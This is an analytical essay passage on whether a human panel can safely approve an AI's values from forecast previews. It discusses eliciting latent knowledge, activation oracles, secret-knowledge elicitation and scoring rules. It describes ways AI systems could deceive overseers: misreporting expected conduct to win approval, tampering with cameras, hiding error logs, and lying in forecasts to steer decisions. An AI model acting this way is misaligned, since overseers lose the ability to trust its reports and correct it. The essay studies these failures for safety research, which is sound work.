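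The study also gives some evidence that language models can stand in for people. During training, the language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customers and the raters and also predicted the consequences, and the resulting chatbot worked well with real people. However, these customers were easy to imitate because the researchers had given the model each one's requirements. In a forecast for the medical AI, the simulator would have to infer what patients, nurses and voters want and how they would react to untried policies.

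### How well AI systems forecast real events

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with records of unusually accurate forecasting. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens, and one who gives it a 50% chance scores 0.25.

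The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best language models were 0.017 points behind superforecasters. If progress continued at the same rate, they would catch up around November 2026. By July, the accuracy of several systems was already statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

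The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models make forecasts. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. The remaining difference in accuracy between this system and the superforecasters could easily be chance. If they were equally accurate, a difference at least that large would arise about 41% of the time.

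Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of leading bots on 99 questions in early 2026. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the bots averaged −1.25, which is too close to zero to show that either team was better. In the second quarter of 2025, they had averaged −20.03. But nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won a Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. A single win may be partly luck, because a cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes such tournaments as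 closer to exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests. Its author, who works with an AI forecasting company, nevertheless thinks AI forecasters are now close to human performance, which he did not think a year earlier.

Good Judgment, which provides forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, from people who worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and teams do better than individuals. The institute itself warns that its comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus as reporting that its professional forecasters lead "by a large margin." That lead fits the results from mid-2025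 but not the near tie in 2026.

Its complaint about copying matters more for previews. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms and shows the AI systems the current market price, which they can use as a ready-made probability. GPT-4.5's forecasts followed the prices it was shown almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.994. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters and found that 442 scored worse than the price. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none reliably beat it. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't either, so this is not evidence that people are better than AI.

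A market price combines the judgement of many people who have thought about the question. No such price would exist for the medical AI's effect on rural hospitals unless the ministry set up a market. Without one, a forecaster that gets most of its accuracy from other people's forecasts would be much less useful. The Metaculus comparison is more reassuring because Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, but the bots could still search the news for other people's opinions.

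### Conditional, distant and rare events

Most of these questions are about what will happen, while a preview has to predict what will happen if the AI adopts certain values. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before the article. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and did not seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts interviewed for the article thought AI systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but expected them to improve gradually. So even if AI has reached parity on ordinary questions, it may not have reached it on the conditional questions that previews depend on.

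A correct answer to a conditional question can also mislead if the condition is itself evidence about a country's circumstances. Suppose countries hand their hospitals to an AI only when their health services are collapsing. More patients might then die in countries that adopt the AI's values than in countries that reject them, even if the AI saves lives everywhere. The panel wants to know what its own approval would change, not how countries that approve tend to fare.

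Accuracy over a few months is also weak evidence that a preview covering decades will be accurate. All the questions in the Metaculus comparison had answers within about five months. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, an advantage of about eight months.

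A longer test began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their answers to 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025, and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. But this covers only about three years, less than a third as long as the medical panel's preview, and a forecaster for CEV would have to look much further ahead.

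Researchers can't easily make up for this by asking today's AI systems to predict the events of the last twenty years. The systems learned from texts that describe those years, so they may remember the answer instead of forecasting it. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome often leaks into such tests even when the events are more recent. Testing a ten-year forecast properly takes ten years, and by then the forecaster may no longer be in use.

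Telling the Future attributes much of AI forecasters' strength to speed, which lets them support almost every part of a forecast with detailed analysis and records of how often similar things happened before. No such records exist for the first time a powerful AI takes on a new set of values, so the forecasters would lose part of this advantage. The article also notes that AI forecasters sometimes mishandle probabilities, trust their own reasoning too much, and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

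Average accuracy is an especially poor measure of how well a forecaster predicts rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1%, but a forecaster puts it at 0.1%. The error worsens the expected Brier score by the square of the difference, 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008, which is roughly 200 times smaller than the 0.017-point gap that once separated AI systems from superforecasters. A forecaster could therefore underestimate the chance of every such disaster by a factor of ten and still score almost as well. For a judge whose main job is to prevent catastrophes, this may be the worst mistake the forecaster can make.

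Bostrom thought that a superintelligent oracle's forecast would probably be better than ours. The evidence on short-range questions makes this plausible. But people have such a short record of forecasting the distant future that an oracle could do it better than we do and still not be reliable enough to depend on.

### Predicting the AI's own conduct

The medical AI would make an enormous number of decisions over ten years, so a forecaster that understands the country perfectly could still be wrong if it misunderstands the AI.

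*Looking Inward* (2024) tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour. Researchers trained one model to answer questions about what it would do in hypothetical situations, such as whether its response to a certain prompt would favour the short-term or the long-term option. They trained a second model to predict the first, using examples of what the first actually did. If the first model has some access to its own tendencies that outsiders lack, it should predict itself better than the second model does, even if the second is more capable in general. It did so in experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models. The first model also continued to predict itself accurately after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour.

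This is a reason to let the AI that will run the hospitals forecast its own conduct, instead of using a separate oracle. But this AI may have the most to gain from approval, which could give it a reason to misreport what it expects to do.

The panel also needs the forecast before the candidate values take effect, but the model in the experiment predicted its new behaviour after the change. The ministry could install the values in an isolated copy of the AI and question the copy. The copy might predict its own behaviour accurately, but it would already have the values the panel is trying to judge.

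The experiment also asked about simple properties of single responses, whereas running a health service involves years of decisions, in situations that depend on earlier decisions and on how people reacted to them. The AI may replace itself with a more capable successor, as Yudkowsky allows in the case of CEV. Predicting every decision of that successor would require a forecaster about as capable as the successor.

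A forecaster may be able to predict the result of an AI's decisions without predicting each decision. A beginner at chess can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without knowing the moves in advance. But the beginner knows what a loss looks like. If the forecaster can predict only that the AI will gain as many years of healthy life as possible for the money, the panel still won't know what that would mean for rural hospitals, which is the kind of thing it wanted to learn from a preview.

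### Simulated people who might be sentient

The forecaster also has to predict how patients, doctors and everyone else will behave. In his CEV paper, Yudkowsky considers the possibility that an AI can model people well enough only by simulating them in so much detail that the simulations are themselves people. In that case, an explorable preview of a terrible health service would contain patients who were really in pain, and they would have suffered even if the panel went on to reject the candidate values. If the forecaster ran a thousand simulated futures to estimate probabilities, it might create a thousand populations of such people.

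Yudkowsky replies that a rough prediction doesn't have to work like this, since he can imagine what another person would do without creating a new person in his head. An AI could likewise use models too simple to be sentient, though he concedes this may limit how accurately it can predict individuals. He thinks it might still predict some of a whole population's shared wishes much more reliably than any one person's wishes.

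Suppose each of a million people has an 80% chance of supporting a policy, independently of the others. The forecaster can't say with confidence what any one of them will decide, but the share who support the policy will almost certainly be within 0.2 percentage points of 80%. This favours previewing summary statistics over a simulated hospital full of individual patients, but only if the errors in the individual predictions cancel out. If the forecaster underestimates how much everyone values having a hospital nearby, a larger population won't correct the mistake.

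Yudkowsky worries that forbidding sentient simulations might systematically bias the results or stop the extrapolation from getting started at all. It might also prevent the AI from predicting what people would decide about particular moral questions, including what counts as a sentient simulation. In the medical forecast, a simplified model of a patient might predict hospital visits well but misjudge how months of severe pain would change what that patient wants, which would make the forecast least reliable for the people with the most at stake.

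Even without this restriction, no simulation of people could be perfect. Yudkowsky mentions that quantum events can make two identical copies of a person diverge. He therefore wants the AI to predict only general features of the result that it can be confident about. If the uncertainty becomes too great, a young AI should leave the problem open rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend its work or shut down in a controlled way.

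A forecaster that followed the same rule would leave parts of the preview blank. In a table, it could write "unknown" for the number of rural hospitals. In a simulation, it would have to stop visitors from entering some wards, or tell them that what they see there is invented.

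## Why approval depends on the forecaster

The panel in the medical example votes ten years before anyone can see how the hospitals turn out. The central argument against relying on ratification starts from this delay.

1. The judge responds to the preview and not to the future itself.
2. The preview comes from the forecaster, and from whoever selects and presents parts of the forecast.
3. If bad candidate values lead to the same preview as good ones, the judge will approve them just as readily.
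4. A yes is therefore evidence that the values are good only to the extent that bad values would have led to a worse-looking preview.

A judge with some expertise can resist step 3 a little. A doctor on the panel might notice that the predicted number of surgeons could not carry out the predicted number of operations, and vote no even though the preview looks wonderful. But a misleading preview would still get past the doctor if it were consistent enough.

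Ratification is still useful if the forecaster is easier to assess than the values, because it replaces a question about the values with one about the forecaster. A project that can't tell whether its candidate values are good may still be able to tell whether its forecaster is reliable, for example by testing it on events that people can check.

### How much a yes is worth

Let p be the chance, before anyone looks at a preview, that the candidate values are good. The judge approves a share a of the futures that look good and a share b of those that look bad. If the values are bad, the preview shows this with probability q. Assume for now that good values always look good.

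Good values then win approval with probability pa. Bad values can win it in spite of a truthful preview, with probability (1 − p)qb, or because the preview makes them look good, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q)a. The chance that approved values really are good is pa divided by the sum of all three:

P(good given yes) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(qb + (1 − q)a))

Suppose that p is 70%, and that the judge approves 95% of the futures that look good and 5% of those that look bad.

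| Chance that a preview of bad values is truthful (q) | Chance that approved values are good |
|---|---|
| 100% | 97.8% |
| 90% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 81.6% |
| 0% | 70% |

The judge is as careful in the bottom row as in the top row, but the judge's approval in the bottom row leaves the chance at 70%, the same as before the judge looked.

A better judge can't make up for a poor forecaster. When q is 50%, replacing the ordinary judge with a perfect one, who approves everything that looks good and nothing that looks bad, raises the result from 81.6% to only 82.4%. Keeping the ordinary judge and raising q to 75% increases it to 89.0%.

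A forecaster can be accurate on average and still have a low q. Suppose only one candidate in a hundred is bad and the forecaster makes every candidate look good. Its previews are right 99% of the time, but q is zero and the judge's approval carries no information. Good average scores on ordinary forecasting questions are therefore weak evidence about q. To measure q, a team would have to give the forecaster values it knows are bad and count how many of the previews show that they are bad. The team can only do this with bad values it recognises, and those may also be the easiest for the forecaster to get right.

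Approval can be evidence against the values if bad values look good more often than good values do. Suppose good values look good 80% of the time and bad values look good 90% of the time. Approved values then have a 67.6% chance of being good, which is lower than before the vote. This could happen if honest previews of good futures contain things that shock people, as Yudkowsky expects, while previews of bad futures leave shocking things out.

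### When one mistake spoils both the values and the forecast

Bad values and bad forecasts can have the same cause. Suppose the medical AI learned what health is from hospital records that list patients as recovered when they stop coming back. Closing a rural hospital will then have an advantage by the AI's values, because patients who can't reach another hospital will be listed as recovered. A forecaster trained on the same records will predict that the closure will improve rural health. Questioning the forecaster would not help, even if it answers honestly, because nothing in its training data shows that these patients are still ill.

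Such a mistake can also make the team overestimate q. Suppose testers plant a variety of bad values and the forecaster reveals 95% of them. The team calculates that approved values have a 95.9% chance of being good. But if half of the bad values that arise in practice come from mistakes the forecaster shares, and it never reveals those, q is only 47.5% and the chance that approved values are good is 80.9%.

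If an AI forecasts the consequences of its own values, any false belief that shaped those values will probably shape the forecast too. A separate forecaster might avoid that mistake, but the experiments in *Looking Inward* suggest it may be worse at predicting what the AI will do. The ministry would have to decide which of these risks concerns it more.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, for neglecting tool AI, which he considered much safer than agent AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a reader's repost of part of his critique, explains the difference. Both kinds of AI calculate which action would do most to maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises its calculation for the user, including the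 results it expects along the way and other actions that scored well.

Karnofsky's model for an AI tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. If the user doesn't like the route, she can change the settings or ignore it. He argues that the program has no goal it could advance by tricking her. He accepts that a very capable tool might misunderstand a question, but sees no reason to expect it to manipulate anyone when it displays its results. He also suggests that people could use such a tool to test goals safely before giving them to an agent, which comes close to previewing candidate values.

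*Tools versus agents*, a discussion of Karnofsky's proposal, describes a hypothetical AI that has to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out either plan, but people who see both on a screen can choose the second.

The choice is easy because each plan fits on one line that includes what matters. In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky asks how a real plan would be reduced to such a line. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check even how the protein will fold. To explain its recommendation, the AI has to leave out nearly everything, so its programmers have to specify what makes one explanation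 better than another.

Yudkowsky finds a danger in each of the obvious ways to reward the AI. If programmers reward it for accurate predictions, it may make self-fulfilling ones. He borrows a commenter's example of a patient who asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The AI tells the patient that he is certain to die soon, he kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost. If programmers instead reward the AI for good results, it might tell people something false because acting on it leads to a result the AI counts as good.

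A more careful goal would be to make the user's beliefs about the relevant consequences more accurate. Yudkowsky points out that this sounds much scarier than "describe the consequences," because the AI has to model the user's mind and choose explanations by how they will affect it. The programmers would still have to define "relevant."

Google Maps avoids these difficulties because people broadly agree on what matters about a route. Its designers could decide in advance to show the time and distance, so the program doesn't have to work out what its users value. A medical forecaster could also work from a fixed list, and it would then have no more reason than Google Maps to manipulate the panel. But the panel would learn only about harms that somebody had already thought of. The forecaster can reveal other harms only if it judges for itself what the panel would want to know, and in that case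 Karnofsky's comparison with Google Maps no longer applies.

A later critique, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, warns that an AI's answers might manipulate users into asking easy but useless questions. The medical panel could spend its whole session asking about waiting times, which the forecaster predicts well, and never ask about patients who no longer appear in the records.

### Whether the AI knows what people would object to

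People most need a preview when an AI has failed to learn their values, but Grace doubts that such an AI could point out what they would dislike. She thinks human review is useful only in a fairly narrow range of AI capability, where the AI lacks some details of people's values but can still point to the part of the world where each important missing detail will make a difference.

For example, the medical AI may not have learned that people mind dying far from home. Its preview could then list deaths by age, cause and cost but not by place, and the panel would see nothing to object to.

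One possible answer to Grace is that an AI may know what people would object to without caring about it. People understand that natural selection favoured whatever helped their ancestors leave descendants, yet few of them try to have as many children as possible. Similarly, the medical AI might correctly predict an outcry over deaths in the countryside but have values that give it no reason to prevent the deaths. A capable forecaster can learn what people object to as it learns other facts about the world. In the experiments of Liang and colleagues, the language model that stood in for customers could already predict some simple human reactions.

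This is a good answer to the claim that the AI must lack the knowledge. Listing people's objections also takes less understanding than having good values. A pharmacist can list the side effects patients complain about without knowing how any one patient would weigh them against a longer life. So a forecaster could know enough to warn the panel but not enough to decide for it.

But an AI that wanted approval could use the same knowledge to decide what to leave out, and an AI that doesn't care about people's objections needs some other reason to report them. q is then roughly the chance that the forecaster knows about a harm multiplied by the chance that it reports a harm it knows about. If both are 90%, q is 81%. If it knows about 90% of harms but reports only half of those, q is 45%. So the answer to Grace works only if people can also get the forecaster to report what it knows.

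### The diamond in the vault

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, call this reporting problem "eliciting latent knowledge." *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery in ways too complicated for people to follow. Part of the AI, called the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show for any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose videos they would rate highly.

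Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce videos that look just as good. The predictor's forecast is correct in all these cases, because the camera will show a diamond. But to predict the video after a swap, the predictor must represent the swap in some form. If people could reliably extract from it whether the diamond was still there, they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

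Christiano and colleagues first consider adding a "reporter," a part of the AI that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. People train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the right answer, and hope it will also answer honestly when they can't check.

This training could produce either of two different reporters. A direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For instance, the predictor might track what is at every point in space, and the translator would look up the diamond's position and report that it is in a robber's bag. A human simulator reports what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video. Whenever people are right, the two reporters give the same answers, so the training data can't distinguish them. If people sometimes get the training answers wrong, the human simulator scores better, because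 it reproduces their mistakes. But when a theft is clever enough to fool people, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a comic example in which a man asks such an AI for a superintelligent insight. It replies that a group he already dislikes causes all the world's problems, and he is delighted. A human simulator would be equally useless to the medical panel, because if asked whether patients were dying at home, it would give the answer the panel would have reached from the preview anyway.

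Christiano and colleagues then look for training data that would favour the direct translator. For example, one person could operate the vault, try to deceive another, and record the true answer. If she exploits one of a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of, and the observer doesn't consider that one, a reporter that simulates the observer will get the answer wrong. But training might then produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. That reporter would pass every test of this kind and still miss a trick that no human could think of. After trying several such schemes, they conclude that better data alone is not enough in the worst case.

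They discard a method as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails, so they have not shown that ordinary training usually produces human simulators. It might usually produce direct translators, but a panel would have trouble telling which kind it had, because the two differ only where people can't check the answers.

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center was optimistic about making significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge within a year. Its follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, tries to distinguish a safe diamond from a faked camera image by how the prediction arises inside the AI. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) takes a negative view of the general problem. Even if no method can guarantee honest answers from every AI, some may work well on particular ones, and experimenters have been trying to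 find them.

### What researchers have recovered so far

There is good evidence that today's language models contain information that they leave out of their answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find signs of the truth in a model's internal states without labelling those states in advance. The paper proposes training a model on judgements from evaluators of differing quality, with each judgement labelled by the evaluator's quality, and later prompting it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Training includes no judgements from an ideal evaluator, so the model would have to extrapolate correctly.

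In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model, for example, gave advice that suited a woman but claimed not to know the user's sex. A second language model then tried to discover the secret. One of the most effective methods was to begin the first model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and let it finish the sentence. Methods that examined the model's internal states also helped, but less.

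Secrets that researchers plant in a model may be unusually easy to find. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studies Chinese models that their developers trained to censor political topics. These models often give false answers about the Tiananmen Square protests, for example, but sometimes give correct ones, which suggests that they have learned the facts. On 90 difficult questions, several methods made truthful answers more common, including having the model continue a piece of text instead of using the usual chat format, and training it on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. No method eliminated false answers. When asked to judge whether their own answers were false, the models did nearly as well as an uncensored model.

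These results are encouraging for previews because they show that a model can give a false answer and still recognise that it is false when asked another way. But the researchers had an answer key of more than 1,500 facts, extracted from an uncensored model and checked with another. A panel asking about hospitals ten years from now would have no such key, so it could not tell which style of questioning had produced the honest forecast.

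Other researchers try to find the answer in the model's internal state, which at any moment is a long list of numbers called activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that these oracles matched or beat the best methods based on the model's inputs and outputs in two of three tests. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic train a system to describe activations in ordinary language. They report that AI investigators given these descriptions did better than others at examining a model that had been deliberately misaligned. Anthropic has also released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, for comparing such methods.

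This kind of reader is itself an AI system that the panel would have to trust. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on Anthropic's method, notes that the descriptions can contain false claims, so investigators need to confirm them independently. It also warns against rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions, because the model could learn to get such descriptions from the reader. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) says that auditors need reliable estimates of how likely an oracle is to be right, which current oracles don't give. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how a reader can develop blind spots for the information it is supposed to reveal.

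The performance of these readers also varies widely from one model to another. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used an activation oracle to detect lies by eight models that denied having a hidden goal. When set to raise a false alarm on 2% of honest answers, the oracle caught 18 of the 282 lies (6%) told by one model and between 13% and 99% of the lies told by each of the others. Suppose the medical panel relied on such a reader to expose bad values. Ignoring false alarms, approved values would have a 97.4% chance of being good if q were 99%, but a 71.2% chance if q were 6%, barely better than the original 70%. The panel would therefore need to know how well the reader worked on its particular model.

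### Judges who see only part of the outcome

A judge's approval can teach an AI to produce misleading outcomes, even if nobody designed it to deceive. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses AI systems that learn from the ratings of people who see only part of what happened.

In their main example, an AI installs software and can hide error messages from the log that a person uses to rate its work. If the log has no messages about one of the programs, the person can't tell whether the AI skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. When the person is trusting enough, the AI learns to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a person who is too suspicious assumes that the AI skipped it. The AI then learns to produce long logs that the person would rather not read, to prove that it did the work.

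Lang and colleagues call these two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. To define them, they compare how good an outcome is with how good it looks to the person. The overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. On average, then:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

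An AI shows deceptive inflation relative to another if its apparent value and its overestimation error are both higher. It shows overjustification if its underestimation error and its true value are both lower, meaning it has given up too much true value to make a good impression.

They prove that an AI with the highest possible apparent value, but not the highest true value, must show at least one of these failures compared with a truly best AI that looks less good. The proof assumes that a given outcome always looks the same to the person. In the equation, apparent value equals true value plus overestimation minus underestimation. The first AI has a higher apparent value than the truly best AI but a lower true value, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

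Here is how this might look in the medical case, with invented numbers of deaths avoided:

| Plan | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Treat patients at home, where few officials see the benefit | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Treat fewer patients and document every recovery | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Close rural hospitals, so that many deaths go unrecorded | 4,000 | 13,000 |

Training on the panel's ratings would most favour closing the hospitals, followed by the plan with the paperwork. Treating patients at home would come last, even though it saves the most lives.

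One remedy is to have the learning program account for what people could and couldn't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their software examples, with a simulated person whose beliefs the program knew exactly. The AI found the best behaviour in three of them, though the researchers attribute one success to luck. But sometimes the ratings don't contain enough information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI was set to hide errors, so the program can't learn from the ratings how much the person would mind the hiding.

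The theorem concerns training that pushes an AI towards whatever looks best. A single yes or no from the Last Judge doesn't create that pressure unless someone has already trained the AI or the forecaster on that judge's reactions. But previews are worse in another respect than the cases Lang and colleagues study, because everything the judge sees comes from the forecaster. Lang and colleagues assume that what people see depends only on the state of the world. They set aside cases where the AI itself tells people how things turned out, such as an AI that manages your savings and assures you that they are growing when they are not.

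### Whether a second forecaster helps

The panel could ask a second forecaster for a preview and approve the values only if both previews look good. If each forecaster hides half of all bad values and their errors are independent, only a quarter of bad values will be hidden by both. With the same judge as before, this raises the chance that approved values are good from 81.6% to 89.0%. A third independent forecaster would raise it to 93.2%.

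The benefit shrinks quickly if the forecasters make the same mistakes. In the following table, each forecaster still misleads the panel on half of all bad values.

| Forecasters | Chance that every preview makes bad values look good | Chance that approved values are good |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 81.6% |
| Two that err independently | 25% | 89.0% |
| Two that share a flaw which hides 40% of bad values, and otherwise err independently | 41.7% | 83.9% |
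| Two that always err together | 50% | 81.6% |

Buying forecasters from different companies doesn't guarantee independence, because they may have learned from the same hospital records or copied the same published forecasts. The GPT-4.5 forecasts that followed market prices almost exactly, for example, would have closely matched those of any other forecaster that did the same. If two forecasters disagree, the panel knows that at least one of them is wrong and can investigate, but if they agree, they may both have made the same mistake.

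A second forecaster also leads the panel to reject more good values. If each forecaster independently makes good values look bad 10% of the time, at least one of the two previews will look bad 19% of the time. This matters if the project has to end after a few refusals, as Bostrom proposes.

Christiano and colleagues consider a similar remedy for the vault, installing many cameras that watch one another. They think having many independent sensors is sensible but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable AI carrying out a complicated plan might fool every sensor. Even a human inspector would not be a complete safeguard, since in the worst case the AI could overpower the inspector and write the report itself. They also want to avoid having people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it, while that AI keeps searching for ways around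 them.

The vault example also shows a limit to adding a second forecaster. Two forecasters with nothing in common could both correctly predict that the camera will show a diamond. Two medical forecasters could likewise both correctly predict the number of deaths that hospitals will record, although neither had counted the people who died at home. A second forecaster would be more useful if it predicted something else, such as the number of burials in each village, which would still rise with the number of deaths if the hospital had closed.

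## Rewarding a forecaster for honesty

A panel that has to rely on a forecaster can at least try to reward honesty. The usual way is to score the forecasts, for example by using the Brier score as a penalty.

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q and reports p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero if the forecaster reports what it believes. The term q(1 − q) depends only on how unpredictable the weather is. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for saying 90%. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Developers already train language models with such a rule, scoring a model by the logarithm of the probability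 it gave to what came next, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

Most of this theory assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper, where he also ruled out any influence on the event by the person paying for the forecast. The assumption holds for rain but not for a preview, because a preview is meant to influence what the panel does.

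### When the forecast decides what happens

Suppose the medical panel must choose between two sets of candidate values, A and B. A has a 60% chance of reducing preventable deaths and B has a 10% chance. The panel will adopt whichever set has the higher forecast, and the ministry will later apply the Brier penalty to that forecast.

| What the forecaster reports | What the panel adopts | Expected penalty |
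|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 10% (honest) | A | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| A 5%, B 10% | B | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |

The forecaster does better by lying about A. Nobody will ever find out how A would have turned out, so the lie carries no penalty, and B is easier to predict because it nearly always fails. The forecaster gains from predictability rather than failure, so it would steer the panel just as readily towards values with a 95% chance of success.

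*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives an extreme case, using a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. If the best action is equally likely to lead to any of m outcomes, an honest forecast of it has an expected score of 1/m. An honest forecast of an action that is certain to end badly has a score of 1. With a hundred possible outcomes, the forecaster would score a hundred times as much by recommending the certain disaster.

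If there is only one set of candidate values, the bias depends on what the forecaster receives after a refusal. Suppose the panel approves anything with at least a 50% forecast chance of success, and the real chance is 10%. If the ministry gives one point minus the Brier penalty after an approval and nothing after a refusal, an honest forecaster gets nothing. A forecaster who reports 50% secures approval and gets 0.75 points after the penalty. If the ministry instead only deducts the penalty, the forecaster does best when the panel refuses everything, including excellent values whose success is slightly uncertain.

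### Decision markets and the lottery

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts forecast the results of every option and the decision-maker picks the one that looks best. Only the forecasts for that option are scored. Each expert may change the current forecast and earns money according to how much the change improved it.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this goes wrong for a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3. If she says so, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the forecast for wind. If she gives her true estimate for solar but falsely claims that wind is certain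 to lose money, the company chooses solar, which she considers the worse investment, and she can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010 and proved that no scoring rule can give every expert in such a market a strict incentive to be honest if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), extended the result to any market in which some option may have no chance of being chosen. Their proof considers two experts who disagree only about such an option. Both expect the same score from any given report, so the best report for one is also the best for the other. Because their beliefs differ, that report can't be honest for both.

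Their remedy is to choose by lottery. The decision-maker can give the best-looking option a 99% chance, but every other option must have some chance. The ministry then divides each score by the probability of the option selected. If B had a 1% chance and the lottery selects it, the penalty for the forecast of B is multiplied by 100.

The division cancels the probabilities, so the forecaster expects the same total penalty as if the country had tried both options. In the example above, an honest forecaster now expects a penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, while one who reports A as 5% expects 0.63. Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked carry more weight, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

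The lottery has to be real, so the decision maker must sometimes carry out an option that everyone thinks is bad. Chen and colleagues themselves say of a manager who would risk hiring the slower of two developers to get good forecasts, "This is simply not credible behavior". The lottery is much harder to accept when the decision is irreversible. If the Last Judge said no, the AI probably wouldn't run, but it still could. If each refused candidate had a 1% chance of running, there would be a 63% chance that at least one in a hundred ran.

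Making the chance smaller creates other problems. At one in a million, the ministry would have to multiply some penalties by a million, and Chen and colleagues show that the decision-maker's possible losses grow without limit as the chance approaches zero. A developer training an AI forecaster this way would also need about a million decisions to get one result from a given refused option. And if trying the refused values killed everyone, nobody would be left to apply the penalty.

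Chen and colleagues note that, in principle, the forecaster only has to believe the lottery is real. But a project that faked the lottery would be trying to deceive a system that may be very good at predicting what the project will do.

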